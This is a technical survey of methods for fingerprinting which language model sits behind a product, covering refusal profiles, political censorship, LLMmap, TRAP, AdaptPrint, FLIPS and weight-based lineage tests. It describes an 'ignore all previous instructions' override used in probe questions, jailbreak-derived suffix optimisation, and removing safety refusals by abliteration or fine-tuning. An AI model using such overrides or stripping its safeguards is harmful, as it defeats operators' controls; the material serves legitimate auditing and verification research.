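Al Hasan and Biswas argue, based on an audit of open-weight models published in May 2026, that models in the same family have similar refusal patterns. For example, five Qwen models from three generations refused between 0.2% and 2.9% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. If families do keep similar patterns, a tester could recognize the vendor of a model too new to have a published profile.

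Refusal rates vary among Llama models. On the same prompts, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 3.7% and Llama 3.3 70B 0.3%. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model from another company, also refused 0.3% of the time. The audit found no statistically significant difference between families (p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and 0.14 for harmful compliance), partly because it had few generations to compare.

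Size can also affect refusals within a model family, though not in a predictable direction. In the FalseReject test, the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, fully answered 78% of the questions, while the 405-billion-parameter version fully answered 56%. This gap and the jump from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 make it risky to infer a new model's refusal profile from other models in its family.

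Further training can also remove the differences between families. Zhang and colleagues trained five small base models (two Llama, two Qwen and one Gemma) on 12,000 general examples. The models then gave at least a partial answer to 57–70% of the FalseReject test questions. When the researchers added about 1,300 examples of careful, helpful answers to similar questions, this rose to 96–99%. If an operator fine-tuned a product this way, a tester would have hardly any refusals of harmless questions to compare.

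### Political refusals as a clue to Chinese origin

Questions about Chinese politics separate models along different lines. China's rules for generative AI, issued in 2023, require companies to restrict politically sensitive content and to pass a security assessment before they release certain services to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. These are the refusal rates when they asked in Chinese:

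| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five models from the United States | 0–2.8% |

On average, DeepSeek was about 13 times as likely to refuse as the American model that refused most. All the models refused less in English, but language made less difference than country of origin. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so it wasn't simply due to Chinese models refusing more in general. Testers can check for this with similar control questions.

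Seven of the nine models are from 2023, so the exact refusal rates are out of date. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect. This timing is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove it.

Testers should read a model's answers as well as count its refusals, because counting refusals alone misses much of the censorship. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and that three American models didn't flag as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and answered the rest with stock statements favorable to China, such as that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory. A model can also give false information. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace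 Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

R1 skipped its usual step-by-step reasoning when it censored a prompt, so missing reasoning is another clue if the product normally displays it. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller DeepSeek model also skipped reasoning for some ordinary short answers.

American models also refuse many political prompts, so the choice of questions matters. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the prompts in an existing set on sensitive Chinese topics, though many of those prompts asked for something harmful. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on openly political prompts about several countries. GPT-4o refused 37% of them and Llama 3.1 8B refused 63%, compared with 26% for a DeepSeek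 model. A tester counting these refusals might have mistaken an American model for the Chinese one. Neutral factual questions, like many of Pan and Xu's, are a better choice.

Even a clear pattern of political refusals may not reveal whose model a product was built from. The DeepSeek model in that test is a version of Meta's Llama 70B that DeepSeek trained further by distillation from R1. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the political prompts with neutral questions about whether the model could discuss the same topics, the DeepSeek model refused 11.8% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.9%. Rager and colleagues also found that the DeepSeek version refused requests in all 11 of their groups of topics sensitive in China, while Llama refused requests in none of them, although the two models behaved much more alike on illegal activities. A product built on the DeepSeek version would therefore have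 a Chinese model's political refusals even though it descends from an American model.

The absence of political refusals is weak evidence that a product doesn't use a Chinese model. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have fine-tuned R1 on uncensored answers, or edited its weights, so that it refuses fewer political questions and keeps most of its other abilities. GLM's political answers changed a great deal when a system prompt just gave it another name.

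Sometimes the refusals return by accident. The search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to remove the censorship. Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter version answered politically sensitive questions at full precision but refused many of them in 8-bit form, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been serving the 8-bit form, which Perplexity had fixed by April 8, 2025. Customers who used the API before then could have seen refusals that had not appeared in Perplexity's tests of the full-precision model.

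## Standard question sets that identify a model

A refusal profile takes many prompts to build, and a cautious system prompt can change it a great deal. Researchers have therefore looked for short lists of questions that different models answer differently, with refusal as one of several kinds of answer. The best-known list has eight questions, one of which asks how to build a bomb.

### How LLMmap chose its questions

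*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) takes the idea from network security, where the program Nmap can identify a remote computer's operating system by sending it unusual data and looking up the replies in a database. Language models are harder to identify this way because their replies are partly random and depend on a system prompt the tester can't see.

A useful question therefore gets answers that, on average, differ widely between models but change little when the same model has a different system prompt. "What is two plus two?" is a poor choice because different models give the same answer, and "Write me a poem" is a poor choice because one model's answer varies too much with the system prompt.

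The researchers collected about 50 promising questions, some of them written by ChatGPT, and shortened the list with a greedy search. They trained a small classifier on the answers to each question alone and kept the question that gave the highest accuracy. Then they tried each remaining question together with that one, kept the best addition, and repeated this until they had eight. This search can still pick a question that does badly alone if it separates two models that the questions already chosen don't. Other researchers have since used reinforcement learning to choose the questions.

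These are the eight, starting with the most effective on its own:

| | Question | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who created you? | Identity, with an override |
| 2 | How do I build a bomb? | Harmful request |
| 3 | How big is your training dataset? | Facts about the model |
| 4 | True or false: climate change is a pressing issue | Controversial topic |
| 5 | What is your data cutoff date? | Facts about the model |
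| 6 | Which language model are you exactly? | Identity, with an override |
| 7 | A greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish | Malformed input |
| 8 | Is 9/11 real? | Controversial topic, with an override |

The override is a run of brackets followed by a request to ignore all previous instructions. This is a simple form of prompt injection, text that tries to replace the operator's instructions. Adding it to "Who created you?" raised accuracy by 4%.

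Identity questions and harmful requests were the most useful for telling models apart. Even wrong names helped. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4 while Phi-3-medium called itself Phi, which distinguished two models from the same company. Google's Gemma models declined to identify themselves, and no other model used their refusal sentence, which was about protecting their internal architecture.

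The bomb question helps identify a model because each model usually refuses it in characteristic wording, whatever the system prompt. For example, Mixtral tended to restate the harmful task, while GPT-4o did not. The override added little here because the refusals were already stable.

Neither kind of question is essential, though. Replacing both with other kinds of questions gave about the same accuracy. Even 30 everyday instructions picked at random, such as "Recommend a movie for me", eventually reached about 90%, so the main benefit of the eight questions is that they require fewer queries.

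### From eight answers to a name

LLMmap has to turn eight pieces of text into something that it can look up. It does this in three steps:

1. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, converts each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers. LLMmap joins the two lists, so each exchange becomes 2,048 numbers.
2. A small neural network reduces each exchange to 384 numbers and then combines all eight exchanges into a single list of 384, called the signature.
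3. LLMmap compares this signature with the stored signatures of known models and names the closest one.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two signatures *u* and *v* it is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |*u*| is the length of *u*. A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Anyone can add a new model by storing its signature, without training the network again. There is also a closed-set version, which skips the lookup and assigns a probability to each model on a fixed list.

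The training in step 2 makes LLMmap robust to system prompts. The researchers simulated many apps by combining 42 models with different system prompts and sampling settings. In about a fifth of the set-ups, they also added retrieved documents or an instruction to reason step by step. They collected answers from each model under 75 set-ups, then trained the network on pairs of answer sets. If both sets came from one model under different set-ups, training moved their signatures closer together, and if they came from different models, training moved them further apart. The network thus learned to ignore the changes that a system prompt makes to a model's answers. For the final test, the researchers used only system prompts that had not appeared in training.

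On the closed list of 42 versions, LLMmap identified the right one 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% with the first three. The lookup version was right 91% of the time, or 81% for models added to the database after training. On the closed list, LLMmap was least accurate for Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused that model with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. An additional classifier correctly determined whether a model was in the database 82% of the time.

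Those results are from 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the newest models on the list. Later tests by other teams gave very different numbers:

- Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, built their own simulated apps and got about 75%. A classifier that passively read the models' ordinary output did slightly better, at up to 79.5%, and a weighted average of the two reached 86.5%.
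- With 27 candidates and mostly long, realistic system prompts, Li and colleagues, who developed AdaptPrint, got 36.6%.
- *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to look for the parents of 22 derived models, and it ranked the right parent first for only five.
- When *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it to check the claims of unofficial resellers, it was 96% accurate in a controlled trial.

These figures don't contradict one another because they come from very different tasks. Checking one claimed name is easier than picking a name from 27, and finding the parent of a retrained model is harder than recognizing the parent itself. Li and colleagues also compared the products with references collected under a single general system prompt, whereas the original test involved training on many system prompts. Someone who runs LLMmap on a commercial product today will probably get a result closer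 to Li and colleagues' result than to 95%.

### Random numbers as a fingerprint

When asked to choose at random, language models favor certain answers, and these differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and GPT-4o favored 42, 37 and 57.

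The full test has ten tasks of this kind, including picking a random letter, naming a favorite color and flipping a coin. Each is given in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 combinations. Bruckner ran them on 165 models through OpenRouter, 30 times each (15 for expensive models), for a total of $34.44. Bruckner left refusals out of the fingerprint so that a change in a model's safety training would not affect it.

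The tester then has to measure how far apart two sets of answers are. Here is an invented example with two known models and a product that has answered the question 50 times:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 30% | 10% | 12 answers (24%) |
| 42 | 40% | 20% | 24 answers (48%) |
| 47 | 10% | 70% | 3 answers (6%) |
| 57 | 20% | 0% | 11 answers (22%) |

Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For each possible answer, let *p* be its share in one set, *q* its share in the other, and *m* the average of the two. Then

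JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

An answer with a share of zero in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

Most of the distance between the product and Model B comes from the number 47. Its shares are 0.06 and 0.70, so *m* is 0.38, and it contributes

½ (0.06 log₂(0.06/0.38) + 0.70 log₂(0.70/0.38)) ≈ 0.23

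With the other three answers, the product's distance from Model B comes to about 0.40, and its distance from Model A is only about 0.009. Fifty answers from Model A itself would typically be about 0.01 away by chance, so the product fits Model A very well. This doesn't rule out a third model that favors the same answers.

Real data are noisier. When Bruckner split one model's answers to a question into two halves, the median distance between the halves was 0.075, compared with 0.489 between halves from different models. Averaging over all 40 combinations separates same-model pairs from different-model pairs better, with an equal error rate of 7.3%. This is the error rate at the threshold where a test rejects true claims as often as it accepts false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word questions, it was 10.6%.

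These figures are for verification, and the method is weaker at identification. When Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbor, 59.5% of the assignments were right, against 18.4% by chance. A nearest neighbor can still suggest where a model came from. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 away from an open Qwen model, about the same as the median distance between two halves of the same model's answers (0.140). Bruckner presents this as a statistical match, not an accusation.

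The method has a serious weakness for finished products, because Bruckner's tests used a custom system prompt that demanded one-word answers. A customer who buys API access can set one, but a user of the chemistry app can't, and the operator's prompt may change the model's favorites. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-13B for four random digits. It always gave 4529 with its default system prompt, 8273 with a marketing prompt and 2341 with a Shakespeare prompt. They also found three models that always answered 1234. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before they answer.

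Token counts can also help identify a model, because models split text into tokens differently and many APIs report the count for billing. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test based on these counts that made no mistakes during development. On new data, the test could compare only half of the pairs of services, and it identified only half of the related pairs among those. Matching counts suggest that two services use the same tokenizer and wrap requests in the same way, but this can also be true of models from different families.

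Glitch tokens might also help identify a model. These are tokens that appeared rarely in a model's training data and can make it behave strangely, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" in early ChatGPT models. Pasquini and colleagues considered adding them to LLMmap but were unsure how reliable they would be.

### A trap for one chosen model

Gubri and colleagues solved the problem of models sharing favorite numbers by choosing the number themselves. Their method, TRAP, checks for one particular model and needs that model's weights.

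The tester starts with a request for a random string of digits and picks a target, such as 314. An algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient then adds a suffix of meaningless characters to the request and changes the suffix piece by piece, keeping changes that make the chosen model more likely to output the target. The algorithm was invented for jailbreaking, where it makes models begin their answer to a dangerous request with "Sure, here's how". At first it simply wrote the target into the suffix, sometimes in Roman numerals or French, so Gubri and colleagues filtered out digits and number words.

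The finished suffix makes the chosen model answer 314, while other models still choose their own numbers. With a single question, TRAP recognized the chosen model more than 95% of the time, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. A model that picked three digits uniformly at random would answer 314 one time in 1,000.

TRAP is very efficient, but few outsiders can use it on commercial models. Anyone can build a trap for Llama because its weights are public, but only Anthropic or someone else with the weights could build one for Claude. A failed trap doesn't reveal which other model the product uses, so the tester would have to build a separate trap for each candidate.

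### Questions that depend on the last answer

A product can easily block LLMmap's eight fixed questions. Li and colleagues ran them through three common guardrails. A prompt-injection detector flagged three of the questions, and a jailbreak detector flagged four. An off-topic filter, set up for 18 different apps, rejected 133 of 144 questions (eight per app). If a tester used LLMmap on the chemistry app, the filter could reject all eight questions and reply that the app only discusses chemistry. Those replies would at best identify the filter, not the model.

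The paper's own method, AdaptPrint, starts by having another language model write a question about the product's subject. For a shopping assistant, the question might be how to choose between two products given a budget and a list of needs. The question should have one natural line of reasoning, so that each model answers it consistently, but leave room for different models to word their answers differently. The off-topic filter rejected only three of 54 such questions.

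After the product has answered, AdaptPrint compares it with each candidate model in three ways:

- Direct: the candidate answers the same question.
- Continuation: the candidate receives the beginning of the product's answer and continues it, and AdaptPrint compares the continuation with what the product actually wrote. It repeats this from three different points and keeps the best two scores.
- Follow-up: the other language model writes a second question based on the product's answer. The product and the candidate both answer it, with the first question and the product's answer as context.

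Each comparison's score is half cosine similarity of meaning and half overlap of short word sequences. The method picks the candidate model with the highest total score.

The last two comparisons reduce the influence of the hidden system prompt. A long passage of the product's writing reflects that prompt, so a candidate model that continues the passage works under conditions closer to the product's. Li and colleagues also tested the underlying idea on four small open models and found that each generally assigned the highest probability to text it had written.

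With one starting question, the test ranked the right model first 56–66% of the time, and with three, this rose to the 80.6% reported earlier. The product answers only six questions, two for each starting question. Most of the queries go to the candidates, which get 15 each, but the whole test costs only about four cents per product. Removing any one of the three comparisons lowered the accuracy by only 5–7 percentage points.

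Some of the remaining errors occur because Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 often writes much longer answers than the other models, which lowers its word-overlap score even when the content matches. With a measure that ignored the extra length, AdaptPrint identified MiMo-V2.5 in 13 of 18 apps, but its accuracy across all models fell to 32.4%.

When the model may not be on the candidate list, AdaptPrint accepts the best match only if it beats the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise returns "none of these". A wider margin rejects more unlisted models but also more correct matches. The method also assumes that one model answers both questions, so a router that sends them to different models could make the comparison invalid.

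### Measuring how answers shift

Two unrelated models may give similar answers to a question but react differently when someone changes a word in it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, use this reaction as a fingerprint, mainly to test whether a suspect model descends from a known one.

A gradient describes how much an output changes when the input changes slightly. Shao and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of one artificial neuron, the gradient carries more than four times as much information about the neuron's weight as the output does. This result motivates the method, but the proof uses an approximation and covers only one neuron, so it doesn't guarantee that the method works on a full model.

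A tester without the weights can't calculate the gradient but can estimate it from inputs and outputs, which mathematicians call a zeroth-order method. The method, ZeroPrint, takes two pieces of unfinished computer code and makes four variants of each by replacing some words with similar ones. It sends all ten to the model 20 times each, which makes 200 queries, and converts the questions and answers into lists of numbers. For each variant, let Δ*x* be the change in the question and Δ*y* the change in the average answer. ZeroPrint then finds the matrix *J* that best fits

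Δ*y* ≈ *J* Δ*x*

and averages the two matrices. If the matrices for the suspect and the known model are strongly correlated, the tester concludes that they are related.

Shao and colleagues tested this on LeaFBench, a collection of 149 models and variants that includes fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a related pair of models gets a higher score than an unrelated pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ZeroPrint's AUC was 0.720, TRAP's was 0.712 and LLMmap's was 0.632. Using more variants of each piece of code raised ZeroPrint's AUC, which reached 0.778 with 14 variants and 600 queries.

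Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, got almost the same result, 0.776, with only 200 queries. They swapped neighboring letters in five words of each question and recorded how each swap changed the answer. They then subtracted the model's average change to isolate each swap's specific effect, and compared the two models swap by swap. When they shuffled the swaps so that those of the two models no longer matched, the score fell to 0.494, which is no better than guessing.

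These scores are too low to justify accusing anyone of copying a model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated models, SetPrint detected 40% of the derived ones and ZeroPrint 37%. REEF, which uses the models' internals, detected 63% in the same test.

### Telling a model from its uncensored copy

LLMmap is poor at detecting that a model's refusals have been removed, which is a serious limitation for a study of refusals. People can edit an open model's weights to remove most of its refusals, a process known as abliteration. In a small experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, an abliterated copy of Llama 3.1 8B was closer to the original than any of four fine-tuned versions were. The abliterated copy answered harmful requests, but it answered LLMmap's other kinds of question much as before. A version fine-tuned on medical data was the furthest from the original, partly because it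 had started to call itself an OpenAI model.

Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *FLIPS* that LLMmap usually misidentified abliterated models as the originals. Their method, also called FLIPS, makes this mistake less often. It prompts the model for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the reply into zeros and ones. A classifier then identifies the model from 57 statistics calculated for each sequence, 31 of which come from a standard set of tests for random number generators.

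This works because a model usually has a strong preference for one of the two words. Richardeau and colleagues found that, for most pairs, the two words were close to equally likely at fewer than a quarter of the steps. The model's preferences depend on its weights, the system prompt and the sampling settings, so a small change to any of them can be detected in the sequence.

The test covered 237 versions of 25 open models. The versions differed in system prompt, temperature (how random the output is) or numerical precision, and five were abliterated. With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the exact version 77% of the time and recognized the abliterated ones 75% of the time. LLMmap, retrained on the same versions, reached 33% at most. The comparison somewhat favors FLIPS, which had 300 training samples per version compared with 40 for LLMmap, but FLIPS still reached 60% with only eight queries.

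FLIPS is much worse at detecting unknown versions. When the researchers left out 10% of the versions, it flagged 41% of their samples as unknown, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Most of the missed versions differed from a known one in a single setting.

### Why one test can't do both jobs

Whether a test should treat a modified model as the original depends on the test's purpose. If an operator downloads Llama, removes its refusals and builds a product on it, Meta needs a test that still identifies the model as Llama so it can check whether the operator follows its license. A regulator who approved Llama because of its safety training needs a test that identifies the modified version as a different model.

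LLMmap is trained to give a model the same signature under every system prompt, so it discards the small differences that a change of prompt causes. FLIPS relies on those differences because it is trained to treat every version as a separate answer. Improving either method at its own task tends to make it worse at the other's. FLIPS would detect even a harmless edit to an operator's system prompt, and an outsider who doesn't know the prompt can't collect a matching reference.

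No sharp line separates a modified model from a new one. Bruckner found that a Nemotron model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 was closer to several Qwen models than to any Llama. Even a robust test may fail to identify a model's parent after enough further training.

A tester can get around the conflict by running both LLMmap and a refusal test, which can reveal uncensoring that LLMmap misses. If LLMmap matches a product to Llama but the product answers harmful requests that Llama refuses, it is reasonable to guess that the product runs an uncensored copy. The tester should first check that the original Llama doesn't give the same answers under a permissive system prompt.

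The table matches the methods to the four questions from the start of the report. The number of queries counts only those the product itself has to answer.

| Question | Suitable method | Queries | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: which model is it? | AdaptPrint, or LLMmap if the product accepts its questions | 6 for AdaptPrint, 8 for LLMmap | The right model has to be among the candidates |
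| Verification: is it the model the seller claims? | TRAP, if the tester has the weights | 1 | Each trap works for only one model |
| | One-word answers, if the tester has a trusted source of the real model | About 120 or more | The tester should control the system prompt |
| Change detection: is it the same as last month? | FLIPS, with saved answers from last month | About 32 | A harmless change of settings also counts |
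| Lineage: did someone build it from a known model? | SetPrint or ZeroPrint | 200 | Both miss most derived models when false alarms are rare |

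## Comparing refusal inside the model when its weights are available

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and says it trained the model from scratch, but the model looks suspiciously like Llama. This is a question of lineage, like whether Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi, but here the tester can download the model and examine what happens inside it when it processes a dangerous request. One method uses this internal activity as a fingerprint. It identified the right family for all 76 modified models in its main test, though it probably works for a reason that has little to do with refusal.

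### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues averaged the activations from 128 harmful prompts and subtracted the average from 128 harmless ones. They did this at many points in the model and kept the difference that controlled refusal best, which they called the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests. Abliteration usually makes this removal permanent. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One of Google's Gemma models, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

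### Turning it into a fingerprint

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the same subtraction to trace a model's family. Their method has four steps:

1. Run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through the model. At each layer *i*, average the activations at the last token of each prompt. Call the harmful average *h*ᵢ and the harmless average *s*ᵢ.
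2. Subtract, then divide by the length of the result, so that every layer counts equally: *r*ᵢ = (*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ) / |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|
3. Average *r*ᵢ over the middle 90% of the layers to get *f*, and scale it to length 1: *F* = *f* / |*f*|
4. Calculate the cosine similarity with the fingerprint *G* of each known family, which is just *F* · *G* because both have length 1. The highest score wins.

In a model with 32 layers, step 3 leaves out only the first and the last.

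Here is an invented model with two layers, both of which count, and three numbers per layer:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful average | (3, 2, −1) | (4, 2, 0) |
| Harmless average | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Difference | (2, 1, −2) | (2, 2, −1) |
| Divided by its length, 3 | (0.67, 0.33, −0.67) | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) |

The average of the last row is (0.67, 0.50, −0.50), and scaling it to length 1 gives the fingerprint (0.69, 0.51, −0.51). If a suspect model's fingerprint is (0.60, 0.64, −0.48), the similarity is

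0.69 × 0.60 + 0.51 × 0.64 + 0.51 × 0.48 ≈ 0.99

A second known model with the fingerprint (0, 0.60, 0.80) would score 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so the tester would conclude that the suspect descends from the first known model.

Real fingerprints have thousands of numbers, but computing one doesn't require all 10,000 prompts. A fingerprint from 500 prompts had a similarity of more than 0.98 with one from the full set.

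### How well it survives changes

Xu and Sheng collected popular modified versions of seven open models, from Gemma 2B to Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how much of the fingerprint remained.

| What someone did to the model | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely) | 0.97–0.99 |
| Adapters (small trained additions) | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging with another model | 0.67–0.79 |
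| Training on DeepSeek R1's outputs | 0.53–0.63 |
| Breaking the safety training | 0.47–0.50 |
| Pruning (deleting some of the weights) | 0.29–0.34 |
| Nothing: the models are unrelated | −0.02 to 0.03 |

The figures for pruning and for R1's outputs each come from a single model, which Xu and Sheng compared with other descendants of Llama 3.1 8B. The 76 models in the main test had gone through only the first four kinds of change, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the method works on pruned or uncensored models.

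The main test was also closed-set. To allow the answer "none of these", Xu and Sheng propose rejecting any match that scores below 0.2. This threshold rejected all the unrelated models they tried. Even the models with broken safety training scored well above it, and the pruned model would have passed by a much smaller margin.

Like DeepSeek's 70B version, the R1-trained model started from Llama's weights, although the paper describes it as a case where the original weights are lost. The fingerprint would probably not connect a distilled model to a teacher whose weights it doesn't share.

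Xu and Sheng suggest that a drop to about 0.5 could reveal that someone has tampered with a model's safety training, but their evidence is thin. Both of their uncensored models are versions of Llama 3, and their list of base models includes Llama 3.1 but not Llama 3. Without a score for the original Llama 3, some of the drop may come from the difference between versions. The R1-trained model scored only slightly higher, although DeepSeek wasn't trying to remove refusals. Harmful questions or FLIPS can also reveal an uncensored copy, without access to the weights.

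### Would any other direction have worked?

Two models can represent refusal alike and still get a similarity score near zero. Training starts from random weights, so nothing makes the 17th number in Llama's activations mean the same thing as the 17th number in Mistral's. Similarly, two accurate maps of a city can give the same street different coordinates if their grids differ. The near-zero scores between unrelated models therefore don't by themselves show that each company's safety training leaves its own mark.

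The scores are about what chance would produce. For two random directions with 4,096 numbers each, the average cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, is

√(2 / (π × 4,096)) ≈ 0.0125

The 28 pairs of unrelated models in Xu and Sheng's test average 0.0115. A direction for positive sentiment or for math questions would presumably score near zero too, but Xu and Sheng don't test one.

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) compared several directions across models. They ran the same 300 reference prompts through each model and measured how closely each direction, including refusal, lined up with the activations from each prompt. This turns each direction into a list of 300 similarities, which can be compared between models even though their internal coordinates differ. The lists for refusal and nine other directions had an average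 similarity of 0.79 across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 for Gemma.

The 0.79 is on the high side, because Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that made the families agree most. But they also built a refusal direction for Mistral from the other four models' directions. Mistral's refusal rate was 22 to 46 percentage points higher when they added this direction than when they subtracted it, depending on the prompts. That would be hard to explain if the families represented refusal in unrelated ways. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) likewise moved steering directions, including one for refusal, from smaller Llama 3 models to a larger one.

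A model's descendants start from its weights and so inherit its coordinates, which is why the fingerprint can trace lineage. The same method should work for any direction that later training doesn't change much. For example, *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested truthfulness rather than refusal, training a classifier on Llama 2's activations to separate true from false answers. The classifier was about 80% accurate on models fine-tuned from Llama 2 and about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on unrelated models.

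It isn't clear that Xu and Sheng's fingerprint measures refusal. Arditi and colleagues kept only a direction they had shown to control refusals, whereas Xu and Sheng average most of the layers without this check. According to *Minionese* (2026), earlier research found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and that a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful. The fingerprint may therefore partly measure whether a model recognizes harm, which would help explain why uncensored models keep about half of their similarity.

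A tester also has to use the same prompts on both models, because the refusal direction depends on the kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusing a dangerous request with declining a question the model can't answer. Within a single model, the two directions had a similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, which is about as low as Xu and Sheng's scores for merged models.

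### Models of different widths

A model's width is the number of activations a layer produces for each token. Cosine similarity needs two lists of the same length, so it is undefined for fingerprints from models of different widths. Xu and Sheng's formulas don't cover this case. Qwen2.5 7B has a width of 3,584 and Llama 3.1 8B a width of 4,096, yet Xu and Sheng report a similarity of −0.011 between their fingerprints without explaining how they matched the two lists.

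This also makes the perfect score less impressive. Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5 7B each have a width that none of the other base models share, so a tester could have traced their descendants by width alone, unless someone had changed it.

Kim and Han's common grid would solve the width problem but create a worse one, because unrelated models such as Llama and Mistral have similar refusal directions on it. The fingerprint would lose most of its ability to distinguish them.

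### Two methods that don't need refusal

In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the weights themselves. They put all of a model's weights into one long list and calculated the list's cosine similarity to the one for Meta's first LLaMA 7B. Ten models built from LLaMA scored above 0.99, and four independently trained models scored below 0.02. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model built from LLaMA to score lower, its performance fell towards random guessing.

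But a dishonest developer can hide a copy without further training by reordering its internal numbers and rearranging the weights to match, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. In the toy example, moving the last number to the front turns the fingerprint (0.69, 0.51, −0.51) into (−0.51, 0.69, 0.51), and its similarity to the original falls from 1 to −0.26. Xu and Sheng's method would miss such a copy. They acknowledge that they haven't tested it against deliberate attacks.

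HuRef deals with this by comparing products of weights in which the rearrangement cancels out. One of these is

*M* = *X W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ *X*ᵀ

where *W*_Q and *W*_K are two weight matrices that help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and *X* contains the model's numerical representations of some rare tokens. Reordering changes *X* and both weight matrices, but not *M*. The size of *M* depends only on how many tokens the tester chooses, so models of different widths aren't a problem either.

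REEF compares activations, but avoids coordinates altogether. The tester runs the same 200 questions through both models. For each model, the tester makes a table showing how similar its activations are for every pair of questions, then subtracts the row and column averages. If *K* and *L* are the two tables, the score is

CKA = Σ *K L* / √(Σ *K*² × Σ *L*²)

where each sum multiplies matching entries. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Since the entries compare questions with one another inside a single model, neither the order nor the number of activations matters.

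Zhang and colleagues found an average score of 0.96 for models derived from Llama 2 7B and 0.24 for unrelated ones. A version trained on a further 700 billion tokens still scored 0.996, but only 0.23 with HuRef. A version pruned to half the width scored 0.97.

Xu and Sheng compared their method with the other two on 48 modified models, and all three identified every family correctly. But when *Beyond QA Matching* tested REEF on a different collection of 34 public models, REEF ranked the right parent first for only 15 of 22 derived models, and in the top three for 21.

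A tester with the weights can therefore trace a model's family without looking at refusals. The remaining argument for the refusal fingerprint is convenience. It is a single list of numbers, so it is easy to store, and Xu and Sheng argue that it would also be easier to verify without revealing the weights.

### Proving a fingerprint without showing the weights

A company with a secret model might be willing to prove which family it belongs to, but not to hand over the weights. Xu and Sheng propose that the company first shorten its fingerprint to a hash, a string of 512 ones and zeros. Each digit records which side of a randomly chosen plane the fingerprint lies on. Similar fingerprints usually fall on the same side, so their hashes mostly agree. The similarity of two hashes is

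*S* = 1 − 2 × (number of differing digits / total digits)

Unrelated fingerprints differ in about half their digits and score about 0. Fingerprints with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, differ in about a third of their digits, and score about 0.33.

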